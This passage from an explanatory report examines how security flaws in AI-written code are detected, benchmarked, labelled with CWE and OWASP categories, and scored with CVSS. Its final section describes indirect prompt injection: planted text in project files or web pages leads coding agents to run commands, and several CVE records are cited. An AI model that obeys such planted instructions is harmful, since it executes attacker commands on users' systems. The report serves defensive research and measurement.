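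The witness proves that the arithmetic can go wrong, but an attacker also has to get that value into the program. COBALT looks for lines without an overflow check and then lets *n* take any value. If another part of the program limits *n* to 1,000, the formula is still true but the attack is impossible. The witness also depends on 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where the same *n* gives the correct size of 4,294,967,300 bytes. The paper's description of these findings as "formally proven exploitable" is therefore too strong.

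Blain and Noiseux gave 500 prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got 3,500 programs. COBALT flagged 55.8% of them. It had a Z3 proof for 1,055 programs, or 30% of the total, and only a pattern match for the other flagged programs.

The researchers also attacked seven of the flagged programs. Six attacks worked. Four caused memory errors, one recovered a password from its hash and one was an SQL injection. Python 3.12 blocked the seventh, although the code contained the unsafe pattern. They chose these seven programs as representative examples, so the result does not show how many of the other flagged programs an attacker could exploit.

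The comparison with other analysers used an earlier set of 50 prompts and five models, which gave 250 programs:

| Detector | Programs checked | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COBALT, all findings | 250 | 162 (64.8%) |
| COBALT, findings with a Z3 proof | 250 | 90 (36.0%) |
| Semgrep | 250 | 16 (6.4%) |
| Bandit | 250 | 5 (2.0%) |
| Cppcheck | 87 in C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 in C | 0 |
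| FlawFinder | 87 in C | 4 (4.6%) |
| CodeQL | the 90 with a Z3 proof | 0 |

According to the abstract, six industry tools together flagged 7.6% of the programs, but that figure counts only the 19 programs that Semgrep and Bandit flagged between them. Of the C programs, FlawFinder flagged four and Semgrep only two, so all the tools together must have flagged at least 21 programs (8.4%).

Semgrep and Bandit also rarely agreed with each other. Together they flagged 17 Python programs, but both tools flagged only 2 of them. The counts also imply that COBALT had passed 8 of the 19 programs flagged by the two tools, although the text describes all 19 as overlapping with COBALT's patterns.

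Of the 90 programs with a proof, the other tools missed 88 and flagged two because of a different dangerous function. This is good evidence that common analysers seldom report unchecked size calculations. A study that relies on these analysers will usually count such code as safe.

It is much weaker evidence that COBALT is right and the others are wrong. COBALT selected the 90 programs, and nobody independently labelled the full set of 250, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Of the 90 programs, 22 were in Python, whose ordinary integers do not overflow. The paper explains only the overflow formula, so readers cannot tell what Z3 proved about those 22. The prompts and results are public, so another team could check them.

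### Models as judges

A language model can review code without a rule for each weakness and consider what a program is meant to do. But it may give different verdicts on the same code. Snyk (2026) tested this by having five configurations of Claude each review the same 10 small JavaScript applications five times, for a total of 250 reviews.

Snyk sells a static analyser, Snyk Code, and used that product's 44 findings as the reference list. A "matched" finding is therefore one that agrees with Snyk's product. Snyk acknowledges that this is not an independent measure of accuracy. Its analyser gave the same findings every time, while the models were less consistent:

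| Findings by the models | Distinct findings | In all five reviews | In only one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched Snyk Code | 158 | 134 (85%) | not reported |
| Did not match | 161 | 22 (14%) | 80 (50%) |

The configurations differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 unmatched findings, and 37 of them appeared only once. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared at least twice.

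Part of the gap between matched and unmatched findings may come from Snyk's counting rules. Snyk matched a finding to the reference list if the type of weakness was right, even if the location was wrong. It counted two unmatched findings as the same only if their type, file and line were identical. If a model reported the same flaw on line 40 in one review and line 41 in the next, Snyk would have counted two findings that each appeared once.

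The models' reviews can also be consistent without being accurate. In one application, all 25 reviews reported SQL injection in a function that only printed the command and never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code missed every time but that Snyk considers probably real.

Finding known flaws is weak evidence that a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code, unless the model is also tested on safe code. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 programs that the models had written and COBALT had proved vulnerable. The models called 70 of them (79%) vulnerable, but a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

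Judges can also go wrong when they have test results to read. In DualGauge, another benchmark from 2025, software runs the code and GPT-4o then scores each test as a pass, a fail or unknown. Farinha examined its verdicts and found several kinds of error:

- In two tasks, the code did not run, but the judge passed every security test after reading it.
- The judge failed two cryptography tests on code that was identical to code it had passed elsewhere.
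- It returned no verdict on 12 tests of a program that had correctly rejected an SQL injection. DualGauge counts a missing verdict as a failure.
- In two cases, it justified a pass by citing the label of a security requirement in a code comment.

To reproduce the verdicts, a second team needs the judge's exact model snapshot, prompt and settings, and the rule for handling missing verdicts. Farinha identifies the version of DualGauge's code but names the judge only as GPT-4o. Researchers should also save each verdict with its explanation, run the judge several times on the same outputs, and test it on copies of the code with the comments removed.

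### Human reviewers

People can consider context that a rule or test leaves out, but they need to share a definition of insecure code. The two Copilot teams judged password storage by different standards, and their results for it differed greatly. A second team can repeat the judgement only if the first publishes its criteria and explains how it handled borderline cases.

Researchers often ask people to review only the programs that a detector has flagged. This removes false alarms but cannot reveal missed flaws. In the login experiment, a reviewer who reads only CodeQL's 8 findings will miss any flaw in the 12 programs that CodeQL passed. To find one, the reviewer would have to read at least a sample of those 12.

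Reviewers should not know which tool or experimental condition produced the code, because their expectations may affect borderline decisions. At least two reviewers should decide separately, and the team should keep their original votes. Farinha explained the failed tests without a second reviewer and after seeing the results, but published the records so that others can challenge the explanations.

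The table lists what a second team needs for each type of detector.

| Detector | What a positive result establishes | Typical errors | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | The code matches a known unsafe pattern or data path | Flags harmless code; misses flaws without a rule | Version, rules, custom queries, settings |
| Executed exploit | The attack worked in the test environment | Misses untested flaws; some attacks end without a verdict | Exploits, container, test data, time limits |
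| Proof tool | Some value makes the formula true | The formula may not describe the real program | Tool version, formulas, assumptions about the computer |
| Model as judge | The model considers the code insecure | Changes its mind; misreads the code or the test result | Snapshot, full prompt, settings, rule for missing verdicts |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer considers the code insecure | Applies the criteria unevenly; overlooks flaws | Written criteria, material shown, number of reviewers, voting rule |

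### A judge-based and an exploit-based benchmark

Farinha used both DualGauge and BaxBench to test the effect of written security requirements. A server selected requirements that seemed relevant to each task and gave them to the agent, or to the model through its prompt. The server had no access to the benchmarks' tests.

On DualGauge, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 59 Python tasks with and without the requirements. In the main BaxBench experiment, Opus 4.5 received 28 tasks directly, without an agent. Each model made one attempt per task and condition.

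| Result | DualGauge, without | DualGauge, with | BaxBench, without | BaxBench, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Secure, whether or not it worked | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 | 14 of 23 assessed | 15 of 18 assessed |
| Both working and secure | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

Code written with the requirements was more secure on both benchmarks, but fewer of the programs worked. The share of programs that were both working and secure did not clearly improve on either benchmark. In two further BaxBench experiments, Claude Code wrote slightly fewer working and secure applications with the requirements than without them (15 against 16, and 16 against 18).

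The security improvement is more credible because it appeared with both a judge and real exploits, and the two methods make different mistakes. But the benchmarks used different tasks and models, so their results do not show how often the two methods would agree about the same program. Measuring that would require applying both methods to the same set of frozen outputs.

The defect Farinha repaired was in the part of DualGauge that runs the code. That part inserted a line above a statement that Python requires at the top of a file, so 22 of the 59 programs written with the requirements did not start. Farinha fixed this with three lines of code and retested all 59 programs. The number that were both working and secure rose from 11 to 18, from slightly below the baseline of 12 to well above it.

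The number of secure programs rose only from 44 to 46. Since only 37 programs could start before the repair, the benchmark must have rated at least 7 programs secure even though they never ran. Those ratings are not useful, because a program that does not start cannot be attacked.

Some of the lost functionality came from code that was stricter than the tests expected. In the main BaxBench experiment, six tasks passed the functional tests without the requirements but failed with them. Farinha attributes two failures to mistakes in the code and four to stricter checks:

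- One program refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret key.
- One rejected a request that contained an unexpected field.
- One required passwords of at least 8 characters, while the test used "pass1".
- One rejected a request that did not state its content type.

The unexpected field was the user's name in a login task. The test registered a user with an email address, password and name, then sent all three to log in. The task described a login with only an email address and password, so the program rejected the request. One of the security tests needed the same login and ended without a result. The program therefore counted as not working and was also excluded from the security assessment.

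After seeing the results, Farinha changed the test values to meet published standards, for example by using longer passwords, and reran the tests on the code that Claude Code had written. In one experiment, 20 programs were now working and secure with the requirements and 17 without them. In the other, there were 19 in both conditions. The test user's password can therefore affect which condition appears better, although these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

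BaxBench also does not score protections that it does not test. With the requirements, 16 of the 28 programs limited how many requests a user could send or how many resources a request could use, compared with none without the requirements. But the requirements for one task did not mention slow regular expressions, and the program failed the test for that weakness. With BaxBench's own prompt that names the weaknesses to avoid, 23 of 28 programs both worked and were secure. This was better than with the requirements because the prompt covers exactly what the benchmark tests.

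Farinha wrote the manual the requirements are based on and built the server, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The versions in the study were released before Farinha used either benchmark. However, 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks were also used in trial runs, during which Farinha revised the agent's instructions. Results on those tasks may therefore be better than they would be on new ones.

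### One experiment, three rates

As in the login experiment, the rate depends on which programs the researchers count. In the main BaxBench experiment without the requirements, Opus 4.5 produced 28 programs. Of these, 26 worked, and 17 of the working programs had no successful exploit. The security tests ran to completion on 23 of the 28 programs, and an exploit succeeded against 9 of those. Each possible headline answers a different question:

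| Question | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model deliver a working program with no successful exploit? | 17 of 28 (61%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| How often is a working program free of successful exploits? | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| How often does an exploit succeed if all the security tests finish? | 9 of 23 (39%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The 61% and 39% add up to 100% only by coincidence. The 11 programs outside the 61% include two that did not work, and the 39% leaves out five programs that the tests could not fully assess.

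The measured benefit of the requirements also depends on which rate is used. The requirements raised the first rate by 4 percentage points, raised the second by 20 and lowered the third by 22. The second rate excludes programs that did not work, so it does not reflect the loss of five working programs under the requirements. The third excludes 10 of the programs written with the requirements and 5 of those written without them. If the excluded programs were unusually secure or insecure, the comparison is misleading.

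A fairer comparison uses only the 17 tasks that the tests could fully assess in both conditions. In four of them, an exploit succeeded without the requirements but not with them, and the reverse happened in none. This favours the requirements, but four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

A result of "no successful exploit" can also mean that a security test did not finish. Of the 23 fully assessed programs without the requirements, 14 resisted every attack. But the benchmark counted 17 programs as working and secure, so at least three of those had an unfinished security test.

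A paper should therefore report the number of attempts, working programs, fully assessed programs and successful exploits, and how these groups overlap, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. The first rate is usually the most helpful for deciding whether to use a tool, since a program that does not work has little value. The third is more direct for studying how often attacks succeed.

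### Why the headlines of 2026 differ

Two widely reported results from July 2026 seem to conflict. Veracode found a known vulnerability in roughly 44% of coding tasks, so about 56% passed. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report found that only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and were free of the targeted flaw.

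| | Veracode | Kabanov |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 80 functions with a missing part | 200 tasks, from short pieces of code to whole projects |
| Models | 11 | 4 |
| Does the code have to work? | No, it only has to compile | Yes |
| Paid for by | Veracode, which sells security software | Checkmarx, which sells security software |

All four of Kabanov's models also appear in Veracode's study, where every model passed at least 50% of the tasks, so the choice of models cannot explain the gap. The requirement that the code must work cannot explain all of it either. Kabanov's models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, so at most 17% of any model's answers were removed. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks, the weaknesses and the detectors.

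Veracode's result depends heavily on which weaknesses it tested. The company used the same number of tasks for each of four types. The average pass rates were 87% for weak cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code on a web page, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's log. The overall average would have been about 85% with only the first two types and about 14% with only the last two.

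Veracode's tasks also make the last two types difficult. The model is given a single function, which often doesn't show whether a value comes from a user. Veracode considers this a limit of the models' design. But Farinha's written requirements raised the number of log injection tests passed on DualGauge from 0 of 9 to 9 of 9. The sample is tiny and a model judged the results, but the change suggests that models can sometimes avoid the flaw if the task requires it.

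The denominator of Kabanov's figure is unclear. Lagonsin first gives 24% to 36% as a share of all answers, but then writes that about two-thirds to three-quarters of *working* outputs contained the flaw. If the first description is right, the flawed share of working outputs was between 57% and 75%, depending on how many of each model's answers worked. Checkmarx said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

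Veracode's study used the company's own analyser as the only detector. The company benefits if readers conclude that they need such an analyser, though this does not make its 44% figure wrong. The figure comes from models that received no security instructions and could not test or revise their code, so it does not measure how often Claude Code or Codex would leave the same flaws.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported the 56% pass rate on July 28. On October 29, Veracode (2026) announced a newer edition with an average of 62%, which lowers the share of flawed tasks to 38%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode calls this a record, up from 68%, but its July report gives 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the top score rose by only one point.

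The average also doesn't cleanly measure progress, because the July edition covered 11 models and the October edition 18. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that newer and stronger models may account for part of the rise. Vonk also found that the pass rates for the four weakness types average 50.4%, well below the headline 62%.

The July edition has a similar gap, which may be because its headline of 56% averages the 11 newest models, while at least some of its breakdowns cover all of the more than 100 models that Veracode has tested since the series began. If the October breakdowns also cover all the models, the older ones would lower their figures and hide most of the recent change. Veracode could settle this by publishing each model's results on each task.

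## How can two teams give the same flaw the same label?

Veracode could give separate pass rates for SQL injection and log injection because it had assigned each task a weakness type. Other teams have to choose the type themselves. Two teams can examine the same frozen outputs, agree that a line is insecure, and still publish different tables because one calls the flaw an input error and the other calls it a memory error. Both may be right, since CWE has overlapping entries at several levels of detail. The teams will reliably agree only if they follow the same rules for choosing an entry.

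### The four levels of CWE

Version 5.0 of the catalogue, which MITRE announced on October 28 in *News & Events* (2026), contains 956 weaknesses. MITRE sorts them into four levels by how much detail each entry gives about things such as the faulty behaviour, the affected resource or the programming language.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A theme shared by many weaknesses | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
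| Class | One or two details, usually for any language or technology | CWE-20, improper input validation |
| Base | Two or three details, enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the flaw | CWE-1284, improper validation of a specified quantity in input |
| Variant | Three to five details, often for one language or technology | CWE-789, memory allocation with an excessive size value |

A flaw that fits a specific CWE entry also fits the broader entries above it. For example, Pearce and colleagues point out that every case of CWE-20 is also a case of CWE-707. Two teams that choose labels from different levels of the hierarchy can therefore agree about every flaw but have no labels in common.

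Broad labels can also hide differences. Asare and colleagues, who asked Copilot to rewrite code in which people had left vulnerabilities, grouped 28 types of weakness into broad CWE categories called pillars. One pillar, CWE-664 (improper control of a resource), covered 94 of the 153 cases. Copilot repeated the human flaw in 26 of the 94 and wrote the fix in another 26. Within this pillar, however, Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the fix for CWE-666 and did the opposite for CWE-119, although both samples were small.

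MITRE also publishes views, which are selections of entries for particular readers. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* describes several:

| View | Contents |
|---|---|
| Research (1000) | Every weakness, under 10 pillars |
| Software assurance trends (1400) | Every weakness, in 22 groups |
| Developer (699) | About 400 weaknesses, mostly at base level |
| National Vulnerability Database (1003) | About 130 common weaknesses |

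MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes its list of 130 entries as incomplete by design. A team that chooses from this list will sometimes have to use a broader label than a team that chooses from the full list of 956.

### Which entries can be labels

MITRE marks each CWE entry as allowed, allowed after careful review of its notes, discouraged or prohibited for labelling real vulnerabilities. It recommends base and variant entries whenever possible, and a class only if nothing more specific is accurate. It prohibits labelling with categories, which are collections of related weaknesses. CWE 5.0 renames categories "groupings" because people kept confusing them with classes.

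Labels in older data often don't follow these rules. Asare and colleagues took their labels from a collection of vulnerabilities dated 2002 to 2019, and one label, CWE-399 (resource management errors), is a category. Eight of their 153 cases had no specified type. Both studies of Copilot's Python code include scenarios for CWE-20, a label MITRE now discourages because people often choose it when a more precise entry would fit.

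MITRE also asks people to label the cause of a vulnerability rather than its effect. "Missing authentication" describes a weakness, while "execute malicious code" describes what an attacker gains, and "unauthenticated attacker" describes who can attack. On the insecure login page, the weakness is that the visitor's text becomes part of an SQL command, and the effect is that the visitor can log in without a password.

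### A shopping list with five labels

Pearce and colleagues illustrate the overlap with a few lines of C from a shopping-list program. The program asks how many items the list should have, reads the answer, and reserves memory for that many items without checking that the number is reasonable. They find that five entries fit:

| Entry | Level | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-20 | Class | The program does not validate its input |
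| CWE-1284 | Base | The unchecked input is a quantity |
| CWE-789 | Variant | The program uses that quantity to reserve memory |
| CWE-400 | Class | A user can make the program consume too much memory |
| CWE-190 | Base | An answer of −1 wraps around to a huge number |

The last problem arises because the program reads a number that may be negative into a variable that cannot hold negative values. On most computers, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295.

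A team that counts every applicable entry would report five findings for this program, while a team that counts one root cause per flaw would report one. One check that the stored number is between 1 and 1,000 would fix all five problems, including the negative answer, so the best label is CWE-1284, the missing check on a quantity. Pearce and colleagues' own experiment counted only the targeted weakness, so under its rule this code would count as safe in a scenario about SQL injection.

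The choice can change a whole study's results. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain the shopping-list flaw and 30 others contain an SQL injection, which the team labels only as CWE-89.

| | One root cause per flaw | Every applicable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from the shopping-list flaw | 10 | 50 |
| SQL injection findings | 30 | 30 |
| Total findings | 40 | 80 |
| SQL injection as a share of findings | 75% | 37.5% |
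| Programs with at least one finding | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The number of findings doubles and SQL injection's share of them halves, although the code is the same. Only the share of affected programs stays constant, so it is a safer main result to report than the number of findings.

Labelling each flaw by a single root cause still requires judgement. Another coder might blame the conversion of a negative number and choose CWE-195, which covers errors in converting signed numbers to unsigned ones. A more precise rule is to find the smallest change that would remove the whole flaw and label the flaw by what that change adds. A user could still ask for four billion items after the conversion was corrected, so this rule favours CWE-1284.

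### A scheme to settle before the experiment

A team can make most of these decisions before it sees any results. This scheme would suit the login experiment:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | CWE 5.0, October 28, 2026, with a stored copy |
| Permitted entries | Weaknesses marked "allowed", from the research view |
| Level | Base; a class only if no base entry fits; variants in a separate column |
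| Cause and consequence | Label the missing safeguard; describe the consequence in a separate column |
| Duplicates | Merge findings in one program that the same change would fix; keep the original reports |
| Unclassifiable cases | Label them "unclassified", give the reason, and include them in the total |
| Detector rules | Publish a table that converts each rule name to a CWE entry |

**The CWE catalogue version** matters because MITRE changes the entries and the advice on using them. Version 4.20, from April 2026, updated the mapping notes for more than 15 weaknesses. Version 5.0, from October 2026, added 16 weaknesses and withdrew three. It also changed the file format in ways that can break older scripts, so MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day with parallel content in the old format. Two teams that used "the October 2026 CWE" could therefore have used different files.

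The rule for duplicates can affect the results as much as the choice of labels. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each write three office automation scripts. Claude Code, instructed to list at most five problems per script, found 45 in the nine scripts. That is the most the instructions allowed, so the total reflects the limit and doesn't measure how many problems the scripts had.

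Claude Code then merged the 45 findings into 17 types. The final list has two entries for path traversal, a flaw that can lead a program to files outside the intended folder: one for paths that come from the user and one for paths that come from a configuration file. Another team might reasonably merge them. Kahn and Hastings report that Claude Code removed duplicates but give no rule for what counted as a duplicate, so a second team could not be sure of getting 17 types from the same 45 findings.

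**Unclassified cases** should stay in the total because removing them makes every other type look more common. They can also be the most interesting results. MITRE invites people who cannot find a suitable entry to propose a new one.

**The table of detector rules** is necessary because detectors come with their own labels. MITRE has compared code checkers' rules with CWE and found that many are narrower than the closest entry. Others have no entry because they concern code quality, or because they name a consequence such as "denial of service". Part of a conversion table might look like this:

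| Detector rule | Detector's own label | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL: py/sql-injection | CWE-89, among others | CWE-89 |
| Bandit: B608, SQL built from strings | CWE-89 | CWE-89 |
| CodeQL: py/hardcoded-credentials | CWE-259, CWE-321 and CWE-798 | CWE-798 |
| Bandit: B105, hard-coded password | CWE-259 | CWE-798 |
| Any rule called only "denial of service" | none | a person reads the code |

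If the team copied the detectors' labels, the same hard-coded password could count as CWE-259 in one program and CWE-798 in another. CWE-259 is a variant of CWE-798, so under the base-level rule both are labeled CWE-798.

### Why yearly lists make poor labels

Many studies take their weakness types from a published list of the most serious ones, such as MITRE's Top 25. That list ranks weaknesses by how many CVE records they caused and by the average CVSS score of those records. It therefore reflects the weaknesses people report in released software, which may differ from those AI tools tend to introduce.

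The latest edition of the CWE Top 25 came out on December 11, 2025. It draws on 39,080 CVE records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) counts 571 ranked weaknesses in the full dataset, so the list covers about 4% of them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) shows missing authorization rising from 9th to 4th place and SQL injection from 3rd to 2nd. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025), which lists the runners-up, shows improper privilege management falling from 15th to 29th and integer overflow in 30th place.

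Pearce and colleagues took their scenarios from the 2021 list, which included integer overflow. A team that repeated their method with the 2025 list would leave integer overflow out, so any change in Copilot's overall rate could come partly from the different set of weaknesses. The team would also miss the unchecked size calculations that Blain and Noiseux's detector was built to find.

Some of the movement comes from the counting method. For earlier editions, MITRE converted the labels in CVE records to a smaller set of entries, but for 2025 it used the labels as people had assigned them. The view that contains the 2025 list had wrong relationships between entries until MITRE corrected it on January 21, 2026, so a script that used the view before then could have grouped findings incorrectly.

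The OWASP Top 10 creates a different problem. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, groups the main risks to web applications under codes from A01 to A10, and reuses the codes in each edition. Several codes changed meaning between the 2021 and 2025 editions, including these four:

| Code | 2021 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A02 | Cryptographic failures | Security misconfiguration |
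| A03 | Injection | Software supply chain failures |
| A05 | Security misconfiguration | Injection |
| A06 | Vulnerable and outdated components | Insecure design |

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) scanned 400 web applications written by Claude Code and Codex. The two largest categories were A05, with 2,503 findings, and A06, with 1,471. The paper also names the categories, and the names match the 2021 edition. A reader who saw only the codes and looked them up in the 2025 edition would mistake the 2,503 A05 findings for injection flaws.

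These lists are still a sensible way to choose which weaknesses to test. A team can label its findings with CWE entries and then convert them to any edition of either list, noting the year. It can't convert an OWASP category back to a specific CWE entry, because the category covers many weaknesses.

### Severity depends on the setting

A weakness type describes what is wrong with the code, while severity describes how much harm an attacker could do in a particular setting. CVSS calculates severity from information that a fragment of generated code usually lacks: who can reach the program, what access an attacker needs, and what the attacker could read, change or shut down.

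For flaws whose effects stay within one component, version 3.1 uses this formula:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*))

*C*, *I* and *A* are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

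Suppose the login page with the SQL injection is used in two products. One is a public shop, where an attacker could read, change or delete all the customers' data. The other is a lunch-ordering page on an office network, where an attacker could read only a few unimportant records.

| | Public shop | Office lunch page |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | internet (0.85) | local network (0.62) |
| Attack complexity | low (0.77) | low (0.77) |
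| Privileges needed | none (0.85) | none (0.85) |
| User interaction | none (0.85) | none (0.85) |
| Confidentiality | high (0.56) | low (0.22) |
| Integrity | high (0.56) | none (0) |
| Availability | high (0.56) | none (0) |
| Exploitability + impact | 3.89 + 5.87 | 2.84 + 1.41 |
| Score | 9.8, critical | 4.3, medium |

The code is identical in both products. A researcher who scores it outside any product has to assume a setting. Kahn and Hastings listed the assumptions behind their scores, such as an attacker with an ordinary user's access and a typical office environment. Readers can then disagree with a specific assumption, which they can't do when a paper gives only the final score.

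Experts also disagree when they do know the setting. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they rated even common types of vulnerability inconsistently. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rescored vulnerabilities from the main study, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before. Having the same person score every finding would therefore not guarantee consistency.

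The severity score also depends on the CVSS version. The CVE record for one flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent, lists scores of 7.5 under version 2, 6.3 under version 3.1 and 5.3 under version 4.0. A study that reports severity should publish the version and the value chosen for each part of the formula, so that others can recalculate the score.

Adding up severity scores makes the problem worse, because the sum also depends on the rule for duplicates. Kahn and Hastings compared the three models by their total scores and found a difference of less than 10%. If they had merged the two kinds of path traversal, the totals could have changed even with the same scripts.

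### When a scanner leaves the severity blank

Scanners often report a severity, and researchers may copy it without noticing that different scanners provide different information. Andročec used npm audit for the JavaScript applications and pip-audit for the Python ones. Both programs check the outside packages an application depends on against databases of known vulnerabilities.

| | npm audit (JavaScript) | pip-audit (Python) |
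|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 795 | 676 |
| High severity | 542 | none |
| Medium severity | 5 | none |
| Low severity | 248 | none |
| No severity given | none | 676 |

An advisory about an outdated package could therefore count as high severity in a JavaScript application but never in a Python one. The effect is large because npm audit supplied 542 of the study's 699 high-severity findings. If the same share of Python advisories (68%) had been rated high, the study would have had about 1,160 high-severity findings. PHP applications had no package advisories because no scanner checked their packages.

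Andročec recorded the missing ratings as missing instead of guessing them, warned readers not to compare the languages, and checked that the study's main severity comparison still held without those ratings. A team that wanted to compare the languages could look up all 1,471 advisories in one database and use its scores for both languages. Those scores would still apply to the flaw in the package rather than in the generated application, which may never use the affected part.

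### How much two coders agree

Even with a written scheme, people have to decide how it applies to each program. Teams usually test whether people apply it consistently by having two of them label some of the same programs independently. The percentage on which they agree is easy to understand but can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything vulnerable will agree most of the time even if neither reads the code.

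Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Chance agreement is the probability that both coders say "vulnerable" plus the probability that both say "safe" if each chooses at random in their usual proportions.

In the Copilot replication, Majdinasab and colleagues had two coders judge the programs that CodeQL could not. The coders first discussed 12 programs together, then divided up the rest and cross-checked 20. They agreed on 18 of the 20, or 90%, and settled the other two by discussion. The paper does not report how many of the 20 each coder called vulnerable, and kappa depends on that number:

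| Programs each coder called vulnerable | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 | (0.90 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.73 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.69 |

The middle row is probably closest to the truth, since the team judged about a quarter of all the hand-checked programs vulnerable. A paper can avoid this guesswork by printing four counts: both said vulnerable, both said safe, and the two kinds of disagreement. The sample is also small, so with 18 agreements in 20, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

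High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. The two coders could have agreed on every password program and still differed from the 2021 team, which judged password storage by a stricter standard. They also answered only a yes-or-no question about one weakness at a time, and would probably have agreed less often if they'd had to choose among hundreds of CWE entries.

The rule for settling disagreements can change the results too. Asare and colleagues had three coders compare Copilot's code with the human flaw and its fix, without telling them which was which. Two votes out of three were enough to classify a suggestion as a match. Under that rule, Copilot repeated the human flaw in 51 of 153 cases (33.3%). Requiring a unanimous vote would have reduced this to 45 (29.4%). The researchers published both kinds of vote, so readers can calculate either figure.

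### Labels for flaws in the tool itself

Labels are even less settled for attacks on the coding tool. Suppose that an agent reads a project file with a hidden instruction to run a command, and does so. The main catalogues describe this in different ways:

| Catalogue | Possible labels | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for language-model prompting | The cause of the flaw |
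| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (2025) | Prompt injection; excessive agency | A type of risk |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications (2026) | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse; unexpected code execution | A type of risk |
| CVE | One number for each vulnerability | A flaw in a particular product |

OWASP's lists are useful for describing the attack to a general reader, but several of their categories apply to this one event. The planted text is prompt injection, the agent's freedom to run the command is excessive agency, and the result is unexpected code execution. A team that counted every category would again have several labels for one flaw.

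CWE-1427 seems more precise. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing the data from the developer's instructions. But according to the mapping note in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a different entry might be needed if the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". A hidden instruction in a project file is an indirect prompt injection. The note does not name the entry to use instead.

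The people who write CVE records have resolved this in different ways. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page by Luxembourg's computer security centre, lists 32 CVE records with the label CWE-1427 as of early December 2026. Several of them concern agents that planted text could cause to run commands, including these four:

| Product | Where the planted text could be | CWE labels | CVSS 3.1 |
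|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro Web | Content that the agent repeats to the user | 78 and 1427 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | A project's instruction file | 349 and 1427 | 6.3 |
| Vikunja veans | Project titles and task descriptions | 1427 | 3.7 |
| Vibe-Trading | Documents and web pages | 1427 | 8.8 |

CWE-78 is command injection, and CWE-349 is accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. GCVE, another vulnerability database, has a similar record for the code editor Eclipse Theia. It lists CWE-1427 together with CWE-829, the inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source. A researcher who searched for command injection would find only Kiro Web among these five products, even though an attacker could run commands through all of them. The severity scores partly reflect real differences. Vibe-Trading ran commands with full administrator rights and no approval step, while an attacker on Vikunja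 needed permission to edit the project.

One of the 32 records describes a flaw in IBM i, an operating system for business computers, that has nothing to do with language models. The flaw lets a user run code with administrator rights through an "unqualified library call". The label CWE-1427 is probably a typing error for CWE-427, which differs by one digit and fits the description because it covers programs that load code from an unsafe location. The record also contains the full name of CWE-1427, so checking that the number and name match would not have caught the mistake, and someone has to compare the label with the description.

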